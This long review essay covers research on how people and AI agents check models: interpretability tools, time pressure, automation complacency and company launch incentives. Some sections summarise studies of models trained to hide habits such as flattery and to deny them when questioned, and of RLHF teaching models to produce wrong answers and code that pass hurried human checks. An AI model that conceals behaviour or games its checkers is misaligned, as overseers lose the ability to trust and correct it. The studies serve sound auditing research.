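A larger set of experiments, with members of the public, supports the suspicion that more information can make people less observant. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same, so any difference between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

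People who saw a transparent model with two inputs were better at guessing its predictions than people who saw an opaque model with eight. But they followed the model's good predictions no more closely, even though most people would have done better to copy the model's answer than to adjust it.

Participants then estimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's prediction was far too high because it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Everyone who had a model overestimated the price, but those who could see its workings stayed closer to the bad prediction. The result was the same in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high, which ruled out unfamiliarity with New York prices as the explanation.

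In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before seeing the model, and transparency made no detectable difference to how well they corrected its mistake. In the fourth, transparency again hindered people who got no warning. When a message warned participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, they corrected the price more, and transparency had no detectable disadvantage.

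Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, in which people focused on the coefficients overlook unusual apartments. Participants in the first two experiments had also guessed the model's prediction beforehand, and the researchers considered that they might have stayed close to that guess. The problem remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for a guess, so the guess can't be the whole explanation.

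The participants were pricing individual apartments, had no release to decide on, and had not been trained to debug a model. Still, the results are a reason to let practitioners form their own view before they see the explanation. The control group in the 2024 experiment also had more opportunity to form their own view.

The same study contains an argument for transparency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their trap by looking at the coefficients, where they saw at once that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. They write that this weakness would have been harder to find in an opaque model. The coefficients that distracted people pricing a single apartment were useful to researchers looking for a way to break the model.

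### Tools that point to a fault

Researchers have used interpretability to find and repair faults in other models too. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) describes work with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example helped or harmed a model. One team improved a model's accuracy by using them to find and deal with mislabelled examples. Another removed harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data and got state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. Orgad and colleagues admit that such successes are a small part of the literature.

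In medical imaging, some models first predict concepts that a specialist would recognise and then base the diagnosis on them. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites one such model, for arthritis in knee X-rays, which performed significantly better after experts edited its predictions. The method depends on concepts that experts choose in advance, and these rarely transfer to another task.

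By contrast, a tool from outside interpretability helped users considerably by naming the fault. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) tested a checker for image-generation workflows, which users build by connecting components that may not be compatible. Some bad connections cause a crash, while others silently spoil the image. Ten experienced users each examined 12 workflows, six with the checker's messages and six without. They correctly diagnosed 36.7% of silent faults without the messages and 83.3% with them, and the messages did not lead them to see faults in workflows that were fine.

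Only ten people took part, but the improvement was very large. The checker has an advantage over a chart of a census model because software can apply the rules of compatibility. There is no rule against income jumping at age 38, but a tool could still flag an abrupt jump and prompt the user to investigate, much as the warning about bathrooms did.

Practitioners often report that interpretability tools work. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) watched ten practitioners use a tool that presents each input as evidence for or against a prediction. Most used it successfully to answer questions, though some struggled with the idea of how common each outcome is to begin with. The researchers concluded that even experienced people need good tutorials. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show whether the tool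 improved their answers.

In a survey reported in *Position* (2026), all nine respondents who used interpretable models said the models had helped, and seven said they had helped significantly. None reported checking numerically whether the explanations were correct. This is partly reasonable, since a glass-box model is its own explanation, but it means the only evidence of how much the users learned is their own impression. In the 2024 experiment, more confident people tended to be less accurate.

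### Tools that read language models

The evidence on language models is newer, and most of it comes from studying AI agents instead of human investigators. Researchers can run an agent hundreds of times under different conditions, which they can't do with a team of engineers. The tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A sparse autoencoder breaks these numbers down into features, such as one that responds to mentions of government regulation. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers questions about the activations.

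For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 language models to have hidden habits, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny them when asked. An investigating agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its habit. One model was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 attempts without special tools, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with an activation oracle.

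That is clear evidence that these tools can expose a fault. But software that wrote many varied prompts for the agent, without looking inside the model, found the same habit in 15 of 16 attempts. Across all the models, the best tool of this sort raised the agent's success from 35.5% to 58.0%. Tools that used the models' internals raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, and lowered it by three or four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

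Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to benefit from useful information. Some didn't use the tool, some followed false leads, and others had the right clue but drew the wrong conclusion. In one condition, agents could read summaries of conversations from earlier automated tests. Those that did asked the model only about a third as many questions themselves, and this group did slightly worse overall than agents with no summaries. This resembles what happened to the practitioners with charts, though agents may stop early for quite different reasons than people do. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams, working with auditing tools, discovered a model's hidden objective.

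The newest tools describe activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents this as a remedy for earlier methods' complicated outputs, which "don't speak for themselves". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave such a tool to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. According to Build Fast with AI, a vendor's blog, the agents found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% when they had only other interpretability tools. By these figures, the relative improvement was large, but the agents still missed the motivation in at least 85% of attempts.

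More training does not reliably make these descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal that a model has silently made something up or followed a misleading hint. Performance on every test improved early in training, but further training could make some results worse. Similarly, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that activation oracles trained on models with a secret word can develop a blind spot for that word.

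All these successes involve habits that researchers had planted, whereas *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looked at unplanted behaviour. In one example, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code that produces a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the names had misled it.

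Researchers collected many cases of a model's behaviour and asked a strong AI model to predict whether a given change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. The predictor could read the original conversation and, in some conditions, also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when models from other companies made the predictions.

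Karvonen and colleagues have a plausible explanation. A planted habit often shows up as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears in the activations but not in the conversation. In the Gemma example, by contrast, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. The natural language descriptions included a statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

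One defence of these tools is that they suggest ideas for an investigator to test, so they needn't be right every time. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had supplied an idea, and found that an AI model could guess the cause of each behaviour from a description of the behaviour alone. A tester can also investigate behaviour like Gemma's by changing the prompt and running the model again, which costs one or two dollars for a full investigation. The tools would be more valuable for questions that no such test can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected that it was being tested, but their answers to those questions are also the hardest to check.

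## How do time pressure and competing tasks change the way people check AI outputs?

Investigating one odd behaviour may cost only a dollar or two, but someone needs time to do it before the launch. In most experiments on time pressure, members of the public solve small problems with an AI's advice while a timer runs, and researchers count how often they accept wrong advice. Few of these experiments involve people who build models.

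### Sick aliens and a timer

For *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so people could find the best medicine by working through the rules. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. It also gave a reason that people could check against the rules.

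The main experiment had 316 participants, who each worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timer. Others saw one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien, but the only consequence of running over was that the numbers turned red. Some participants saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle, some saw it only after giving their own answer, and a smaller group had no AI. The best medicine scored 1 and an inferior one 0.5.

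| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Bad advice accepted, no timer | Bad advice accepted, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

When the advice came first, the timer raised over-reliance from 41% to 59%, a rise that is unlikely to be due to chance. When people answered first, the rise was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

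Under time pressure, people who had an AI worked much faster and their average score fell by only about 0.03 points, while the average for people without an AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI was right often enough that copying its answers worked fairly well when time was short. A doctor in a crowded emergency room might accept a slightly lower score in exchange for speed. But someone examining a model before release is looking for the cases where it is wrong, so a method that keeps the average up but lets more wrong answers through is poorly suited to that job.

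People also differed a good deal in how much they over-relied on the AI. Those who over-relied on it in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the second ten, with or without a timer. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted who these people would be.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. Over-reliance on advice that came first was only slightly higher with the timers on (56% against 51%), which is weak evidence of an effect. The difference seems to have been small partly because people who had worked against the timer kept up the faster pace after it disappeared. If engineers do the same, a rushed release could affect how carefully they check the next one, even on a relaxed schedule, but five-minute blocks are very different from release cycles.

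### When less time means less reliance

Time pressure can make people rely less on an AI. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) gave people spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks, with separate time limits for giving a first answer and for reconsidering it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the first limit depended on the task. When people had less time to reconsider, they were less likely to follow the AI. Overall, they tended to keep their first answers.

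This looks like the opposite of the alien result, but both would make sense if people who are short of time keep the answer they already have. They would keep the AI's answer if they saw it first, but stay with their own if they had already committed to it, because weighing a reason to change takes time. Neither experiment tested this idea directly. Lower reliance isn't always an improvement either, because a person who sticks to a wrong first answer doesn't benefit from correct advice.

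A third experiment fits less neatly with the first two. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had 302 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. In some rounds, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

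Haduong and Smith measured how often people with a wrong first answer switched to the AI's correct one, and how often people with a correct first answer kept it when the AI was wrong. Among participants who also received an explanation written by ChatGPT, the time limit clearly lowered both rates. Simply following the AI would have raised the first rate and simply keeping their first answers would have raised the second, so under pressure these participants seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith attribute the decline to rushing and heavier reliance on the AI, and one participant reported that in the timed cases they "just went with it". Heavier reliance can explain why participants accepted wrong advice more often, but not why they corrected fewer of their own mistakes.

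The time limit was hardly strict. People took about 30 seconds per review with no limit and about 20 with a 30-second limit. They rushed more than they needed to, perhaps because they were anxious about missing the bonus. People also do barely better than chance at this task even without time pressure, so the result may have little bearing on reviewers who know what a fault looks like.

Letting people answer first also has a weakness, because a wrong suggestion from the AI may match a person's own wrong opinion and so seem to confirm it. *When two wrongs don't make a right* (2025) examines this problem in pathology, where time pressure is routine. The researchers suspected that this pressure would make the problem worse.

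### What people do with extra time

In other rounds of the hotel experiment, people lost 80 cents for every wrong answer. They spent 40% longer on their first answers but were hardly any more accurate.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, had more success with time, at least at first. They were studying anchoring, in which people start from an answer that someone has given them and adjust too little away from it. Their model describes how strongly a person favours one of two answers:

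final odds = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

For an ideal reasoner, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the person gives the AI's prediction too much weight.

In an invented example, a student's record favours failing a course by 3 to 1, but the AI predicts a pass. The AI is right 70% of the time, so its prediction favours a pass by 7 to 3. If nothing else favours either outcome, the odds of a pass are 1/3 × 7/3 = 0.78. That is below 1, so an ideal reasoner predicts that the student will fail. For someone with a β of 2, the odds are 1/3 × (7/3)² = 1.81, so they predict a pass.

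In the first experiment, 47 people made predictions of this kind about real students, after 15 practice cases. They then saw 36 cases with the AI's prediction attached. In eight of these, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. The time per case was 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early. People disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases they disagreed about 10% of the time whatever the limit, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree with the AI in general.

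Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Some of the agreement may also not have been anchoring. Rastogi and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, although only 58% of the predictions in the test were right. In the invented case, an AI that is right 85% of the time raises the odds of a pass to 1/3 × 17/3 = 1.89, so even an ideal reasoner who believed the figure would have sided with the AI. A release team that trusts an inflated benchmark score is in much the same position, and more time with each output would help only if the team spent it questioning the score or the output.

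The second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. The most useful cases are those where the AI was wrong and had low confidence.

| What people had | Time per case | Correct when the AI was wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI's prediction | About 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI's prediction | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI's prediction, and a note that its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

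On cases where seeing the AI's prediction made people less accurate, extra time alone made almost no difference. People did better when a note also explained why they might need the time, but still far worse than people who had never seen the prediction. The study cannot separate the effect of the note from that of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group because the AI's help on other cases offset this harm.

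A similar pattern appeared in a longer task with a language model. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as a city council member deciding whether to accept a polluting company's offer. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay using seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements about their trustworthiness. Depending on their group, participants could ask a chatbot about the documents during the first third of the time, the last third, all of it, or not at all.

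With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot for the first third of the time scored 3.80 on average and those who had it throughout scored 3.49, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people who had started without the chatbot tended to write better essays. The extra 20 minutes helped them a lot but did little for people who had started with the chatbot. Those who started with it also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Fu says in *presenting at CHI*, a University of Chicago account, that people with early access added very few arguments that the chatbot had not already made, even when they had time to look for more.

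Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking hardly varied between the conditions, so a manager could not have discovered these effects by asking them. The chatbot's answers were accurate as far as the researchers could tell, so the experiment tests whether people form their own view more than whether they would catch an error. An AI summary of the test results may be the best option for a reviewer with ten minutes, but a reviewer with a week would probably do better to read some of the results before the summary.

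### Watching a system while busy with something else

A reviewer with plenty of time may still pay too little attention because they have other work to do. Psychologists first studied this problem in aviation, and they use the term automation complacency for checking an automated system too little, especially while busy with other tasks.

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. People whose automation was consistently reliable caught far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the automation's reliability. They were evidently able to see the failures, but were looking elsewhere when they had other work to do and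 the system was usually right.

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it. It also found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it. This bias affected teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer is not a reliable remedy.

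Automated safety tests that have passed every week for months are like a reliable autopilot. They give an engineer little reason to open the logs, particularly if the engineer is also trying to fix a fault that is holding up the launch. The cockpit results seem likely to apply here because they depend on how people divide their attention, not on anything specific to flying. However, a missed warning in a cockpit may matter within seconds, whereas engineers can still check test logs the next morning if they have time.

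### Answers that survive a quick check

Unlike the mistakes in these experiments, a language model's mistakes can depend on the people looking for them, because companies train such models partly on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate people's ratings. If the raters are in a hurry, an answer that only looks right may get as high a reward as one that is right.

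In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check the outputs of two small models under time limits. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The 35 people who checked it, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people more than ten minutes to read. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each one was correct. They could write and run their own tests.

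Training barely improved the models' accuracy but made their errors harder to catch. For the question-answering model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The checkers kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the passages both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds, compared with 540 before).

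The programming task shows most clearly how this happened. Checkers in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The trained model's programs were harder to read, which made checkers more dependent on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of those tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

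Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the errors people would have caught in an hour. They designed the programming reward to imitate hurried checkers, so it is not surprising that the model learned to satisfy them. The models had seven billion parameters and date from 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The mechanism is still relevant wherever quick human ratings go into training, because hurried ratings can produce faults that equally hurried checkers miss before release.

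This programming task is the closest of these experiments to reviewing AI-written code, which is now a large part of the work at the biggest developers. It doesn't show how a deadline affects that review. A simple test would be to give similar groups of reviewers the same programs and either ten minutes, an hour or a day to check them.

### What workers report

People in ordinary jobs mention time as an obstacle to checking AI outputs. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 uses of generative AI at work. They thought critically mainly to improve their work, avoid bad outcomes and develop their skills. Some didn't because it hadn't occurred to them or because they didn't know the subject well enough to improve the AI's answer. Others lacked motivation because they were short of time, or because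 they didn't see checking as part of their job. More time would not help with this last reason.

The workers also said that AI made it easier to gather information and produce a draft, but that their effort shifted to verifying the information and fitting the draft to its purpose. The time and effort needed to check whether an output is right therefore become more important. If an output takes a minute to generate and an hour to verify, it puts its user under pressure even if the deadline has not changed.

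Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. The second result seems to conflict with the 2024 experiment on interpretability tools, in which practitioners who were more confident in their answers were less accurate, but the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. Lee and colleagues also measured how much critical thinking workers believed they did, not how accurate they were. The survey has the advantage of covering real tasks and deadlines, but because self-ratings revealed so little in the essay experiment, it is better evidence of what hinders workers' checking than of how well they check.

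### From a timer to a release date

The time-pressure experiments put people under pressure for 20 minutes at most. Most participants were new to the task, and a mistake cost them a small bonus. Developers know far more about their models and have more to lose, although in the hotel experiment, people with money at stake took longer without doing much better.

The alien and student experiments probably apply best to the small, repeated judgements within a release, such as when an engineer reads through hundreds of conversations that an AI grader has already marked as safe or unsafe. The engineer sees the verdict first, has a minute or so for each conversation, and knows that the grader is usually right. This is close to the condition in which the timer raised over-reliance most. The experiments are less similar to the decision to release the model, which several people make over days or weeks,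 with many kinds of evidence and the option to ask for more.

A team with a long deadline also has choices that participants in the experiments did not. It can postpone an examination until after the launch, give it to someone less busy, shorten it or drop it. Over several weeks, these choices may well matter more than how quickly anyone reads an output. The experiments measure how well people check an output already in front of them, so they cannot show how many checks a team under pressure would never start.

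## How do company incentives and roles decide what gets examined?

When a team is short of time, which checks it drops usually depends on what managers measure, who can delay a launch, and who bears the consequences if the model fails. Most of the evidence comes from research on responsible AI, the industry's term for work on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI systems. This work is broader than model understanding, but it includes testing and interpreting models, and teams have to find time for it in the same weeks before a launch.

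*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Conditions have improved in some ways. In the early studies, a developer might discover a bias by chance, or test for one only after a public complaint. Since about 2023, more practitioners have described regular procedures and specialist jobs.

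| | What has improved | What is still a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Some companies have created dedicated roles | Teams are badly understaffed, and managers assign engineers to building models first |
| Time | Some teams look for bias from the planning stage | Examiners work to the product team's deadline, so their evaluations are often shallow |
| Training | More practitioners know about the issues and use software toolkits | Many do not understand the toolkits' measures well enough to choose among them |
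| Organisational support | More companies have internal policies and review committees | Leaders often resist work that costs money or delays a launch |

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work too little priority, and more than 120 report a lack of expertise or training. These counts don't show how many companies have these problems. A problem may appear in most papers because it is common, or because researchers ask about it and recruit the people who face it.

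### What interviews can show

Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work and question them as they go, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews are good at revealing how a pressure operates, including details no outsider would have thought to ask about, but they can't show how common the pressure is or what the same team would have found with another week.

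People also explain their own behaviour imperfectly. It is more comfortable to blame a missed fault on a lack of time than on a lack of attention, and in the essay experiment described earlier, people's ratings of their own thinking hardly reflected the conditions they had worked under. Longer observation can show what a single interview might miss. Passi and Barocas spent 18 months with one corporate data science team and saw it repeatedly redefine what its model should predict. But companies rarely give researchers such access.

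Most of the studies also concern predictive models, not generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where the pressures may be different. The studies below therefore show how incentives can limit examination, but give little indication of how often this happens.

### Goals that reward shipping

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees generally found product teams friendly. One, whom the researchers call Sam, met no hostility, but teams said they had no time because they had to get to launch. Leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and the product managers who controlled the schedule had little reason to spare any time.

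Many of the companies steered their teams by a "North Star" metric, a headline figure such as revenue or monthly users, and people's careers depended on improving it. James, an intern at a company that relied on user engagement, had to justify slowing the product down in places to prevent harm. He needed evidence that the company would lose even more money if it didn't, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The burden of proof fell on whoever asked for caution, and without that evidence the company carried on as before.

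Siva, a director given a pseudonym by the researchers, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because launches already had their own reviews and metrics. He also said he had never noticed a fairness problem around a launch, though academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. He may have been sincere, since a launch review covers only the kinds of fault that someone has decided to measure.

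### When does a day of checking pay for itself?

Sensible people can end up checking too little, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a serious defect that would cost $5 million after release, so the expected loss is $500,000. Each day of checking removes a fifth of the remaining risk but delays the release, which costs $60,000. Repairs are free.

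| Day of checking | Expected loss it removes | Cost of delay | Net gain to the company | Saving to a team that bears a tenth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $80,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| 3 | $64,000 | $60,000 | $4,000 | $6,400 |
| 4 | $51,200 | $60,000 | −$8,800 | $5,120 |

The company should check for three days, which leaves it $64,000 better off on average, and then release the model with about a 5% chance that the defect is still there. More checking would reduce the risk further but would cost more than it saved.

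If the decision belongs to a team that bears the whole cost of delay but only a tenth of the loss, the team will do no checking, because the first day saves it $10,000 and costs it $60,000. One day of checking would be worthwhile only if the team bore more than 60% of the loss. The team checks too little because its share of the delay cost is larger than its share of the loss. If it bore a tenth of both, it would choose three days, as the company would.

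A missed launch date is visible at once and can be traced to a particular person, while a defect may surface a year later, when the product manager has another job. Managers can change quickly; James had three bosses in a three-month internship. A company can also avoid the consequences of a defect if most of the harm falls on people who are not its customers.

The result also depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 5%, no days of checking are worthwhile, and at 20%, six are. A team that hasn't examined its model can hardly know which figure is right, and a team planning a launch has a reason to believe the lowest one.

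### Findings that come too late or lead nowhere

Checking a model is useful only if someone can still act on the result. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had good experiences when a team consulted them while the product was still an idea. But teams often came to them after training the model and shortly before release, when a serious objection meant rushed work or a missed release date.

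Some banks involve their compliance teams before a model is trained. A data engineer at a major bank told Hong and colleagues that designing the model's inputs with the compliance team made it easier to win that team's trust later. In heavily regulated industries, builders and auditors may write a document at this stage that explains each input and why using it should not break the law. Inputs are easier to change at this point, since changing one after training can mean rebuilding the model.

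In the invented example, suppose a late check finds the defect, and repairing it would take ten days and cost $600,000. The company should pay for the repair, since releasing the defect would cost $5 million. But a team that bears a tenth of that loss would lose only $500,000 by releasing the model, so it would do better to ship the known defect.

In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on existing language models. One data scientist described the response when problems emerge late and nobody has a solution: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." He said the team is then stuck with known issues that nobody will ever invest in.

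Even when they had time left, 17 of the 19 struggled to turn results into improvements. One team tested a chatbot with a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The team believed her but couldn't tell whether to change the instructions to the model, the length of its answers or the whole conversation. A low score can be just as hard to act on, and one designer asked what anyone was supposed to do with a 4.6 out of ten. The fault may lie in the model, the documents the software retrieves for it, or the way several parts interact.

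If a team can repair only half the defects it finds, the first day of checking in the example reduces expected loss by $50,000 instead of $100,000, which is less than the cost of the delay. Managers who have seen several evaluations lead to no changes may therefore have good reason to refuse to pay for another.

However, a company that doesn't know how to repair a fault can still act on the finding by holding back the feature or limiting who uses it. Another interviewee asked her colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, meaning how well its answers match the customer's documents. At most, they promised to "monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. The team had never decided what a bad score would mean, so better diagnostic software would not have solved the problem.

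### Settling for a target that is easy to predict

Teams make some of the most important choices before there is a model to examine. One is the choice of target variable, the outcome that the model learns to predict, which often stands in for something that nobody can record directly. A hospital that wants to know which patients need the most care, for example, might predict the cost of their care because its records contain costs. Patients who need treatment but seldom get it will then look healthy. A SHAP chart could explain the cost predictions accurately without revealing this problem.

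Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they choose such targets. The data scientists weighed validity (how well the target captures what they care about) against predictive performance, simplicity, cost and how easily the model would transfer elsewhere. They were often flexible about validity but strict about performance. One would go ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard measure of how well it ranks cases. Nobody had an equivalent cut-off for validity, partly because no single number measures it, according to the researchers.

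The data scientists had reasons for these compromises. The head of a team that built an essay-scoring tool gave up a more valid design because its code was unreliable and the tool had to work in schools across the country. Another data scientist chose not to ask for more test scores because he didn't want to take up more of the pupils' time and judged that the stakes in his tutoring software were low. Problems are more likely when a later team reuses a target without knowing why it was chosen. One participant proposed predicting whether university applicants would achieve a certain grade average because other teams had done so, though data scientists who borrowed targets in this way also worried about whether the targets were valid.

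### Whose job is it, and who takes the risk?

Large software projects depend on modularity, the practice of building a system from parts that people can use without knowing how each one works. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but usually thought that dealing with it was the job of someone earlier or later in the supply chain.

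One engineer had built a translation demonstration from existing components. He didn't take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he hadn't written it. He also didn't think it was his job to look for bias in the translations. He thought the next engineer would know about bias and the client who deployed the service had final responsibility. A technical lead at a virtual-reality company with defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users. His company was changing its process to keep him out of customer conversations altogether.

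Each of these positions is reasonable on its own. The translation engineer could not have foreseen every use of his demonstration, and programmers do need time to program. But he had only assumed that the next person would check, and that person might have assumed he already had. Faults can also arise from how the parts fit together, and nobody examines that if everyone tests only their own part. An engineer told Hong and colleagues that, before integrating a model, he had asked the data scientist to look over its settings, and she told him to reuse the ones from last time. When something then went wrong, working out which side had the problem was the slow part.

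*No One to Blame* (2026) describes how responsibility within a company can be shared among so many roles and teams that nobody has to answer for a bad outcome. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), poor record-keeping makes this worse, because people can't trace a failure to its source and each participant can plausibly blame another.

When nobody has the job of stopping a launch, someone has to volunteer to do it. Sam told Ali and colleagues that it was risky to call loudly for more brakes. A man they call Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work, partly because he expected to be the one to see a problem just before a launch and have to report it without protection. Several interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to speak up.

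The rewards also favour launching, because if Dave stops a launch and is right, the failure never happens and his colleagues see only the delay. The study probably can't show how common his experience is. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, and those with the most to lose may have stayed away.

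### Start-ups

Deng and colleagues conclude that supporting this work is even harder for start-ups than for large technology companies. They cite Crockett and colleagues (2021), who found that people in small businesses and start-ups saw the value of testing for bias and explaining their models, but could do little of either because of the pressure to survive.

The invented example suggests one reason. A start-up with $1 million left cannot lose $5 million, because it would go bankrupt first. Its expected loss from the defect is at most $100,000, so the first day of checking saves it no more than $20,000. If it needs the launch to attract its next investor, each day of delay may also cost it more than it would cost a large company. Customers and others would bear the rest of the $5 million loss.

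One advantage of small companies is that the same person may build and test the product. One designer in van der Maden and colleagues' study worked on a creative-writing assistant at a company of fewer than five people. She ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, checked whether the results sounded like a real person, and marked each one in an enormous spreadsheet. What she learned could not get lost between departments, but she may also have had few colleagues to question her judgement.

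### How a shortcut becomes routine

A team might skip a check once, for a good reason, and then stop doing it without ever deciding to abandon it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar process in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A rubber seal in a booster rocket had failed on a very cold morning.

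Engineers had known for years about problems with these seals. The design allowed for no damage to them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. The shuttle had returned safely, and their analysis suggested that the joint could tolerate some erosion. Later flights came back with more damage, and each safe return made the damage easier to accept. On the night before the last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but managers overruled them.

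In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the managers had largely followed procedure and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives or broken the rules. She argued that their sense of what was "acceptable" had shifted in steps too small to attract attention. She called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal what it once considered a warning by its own standards, because nothing terrible has followed.

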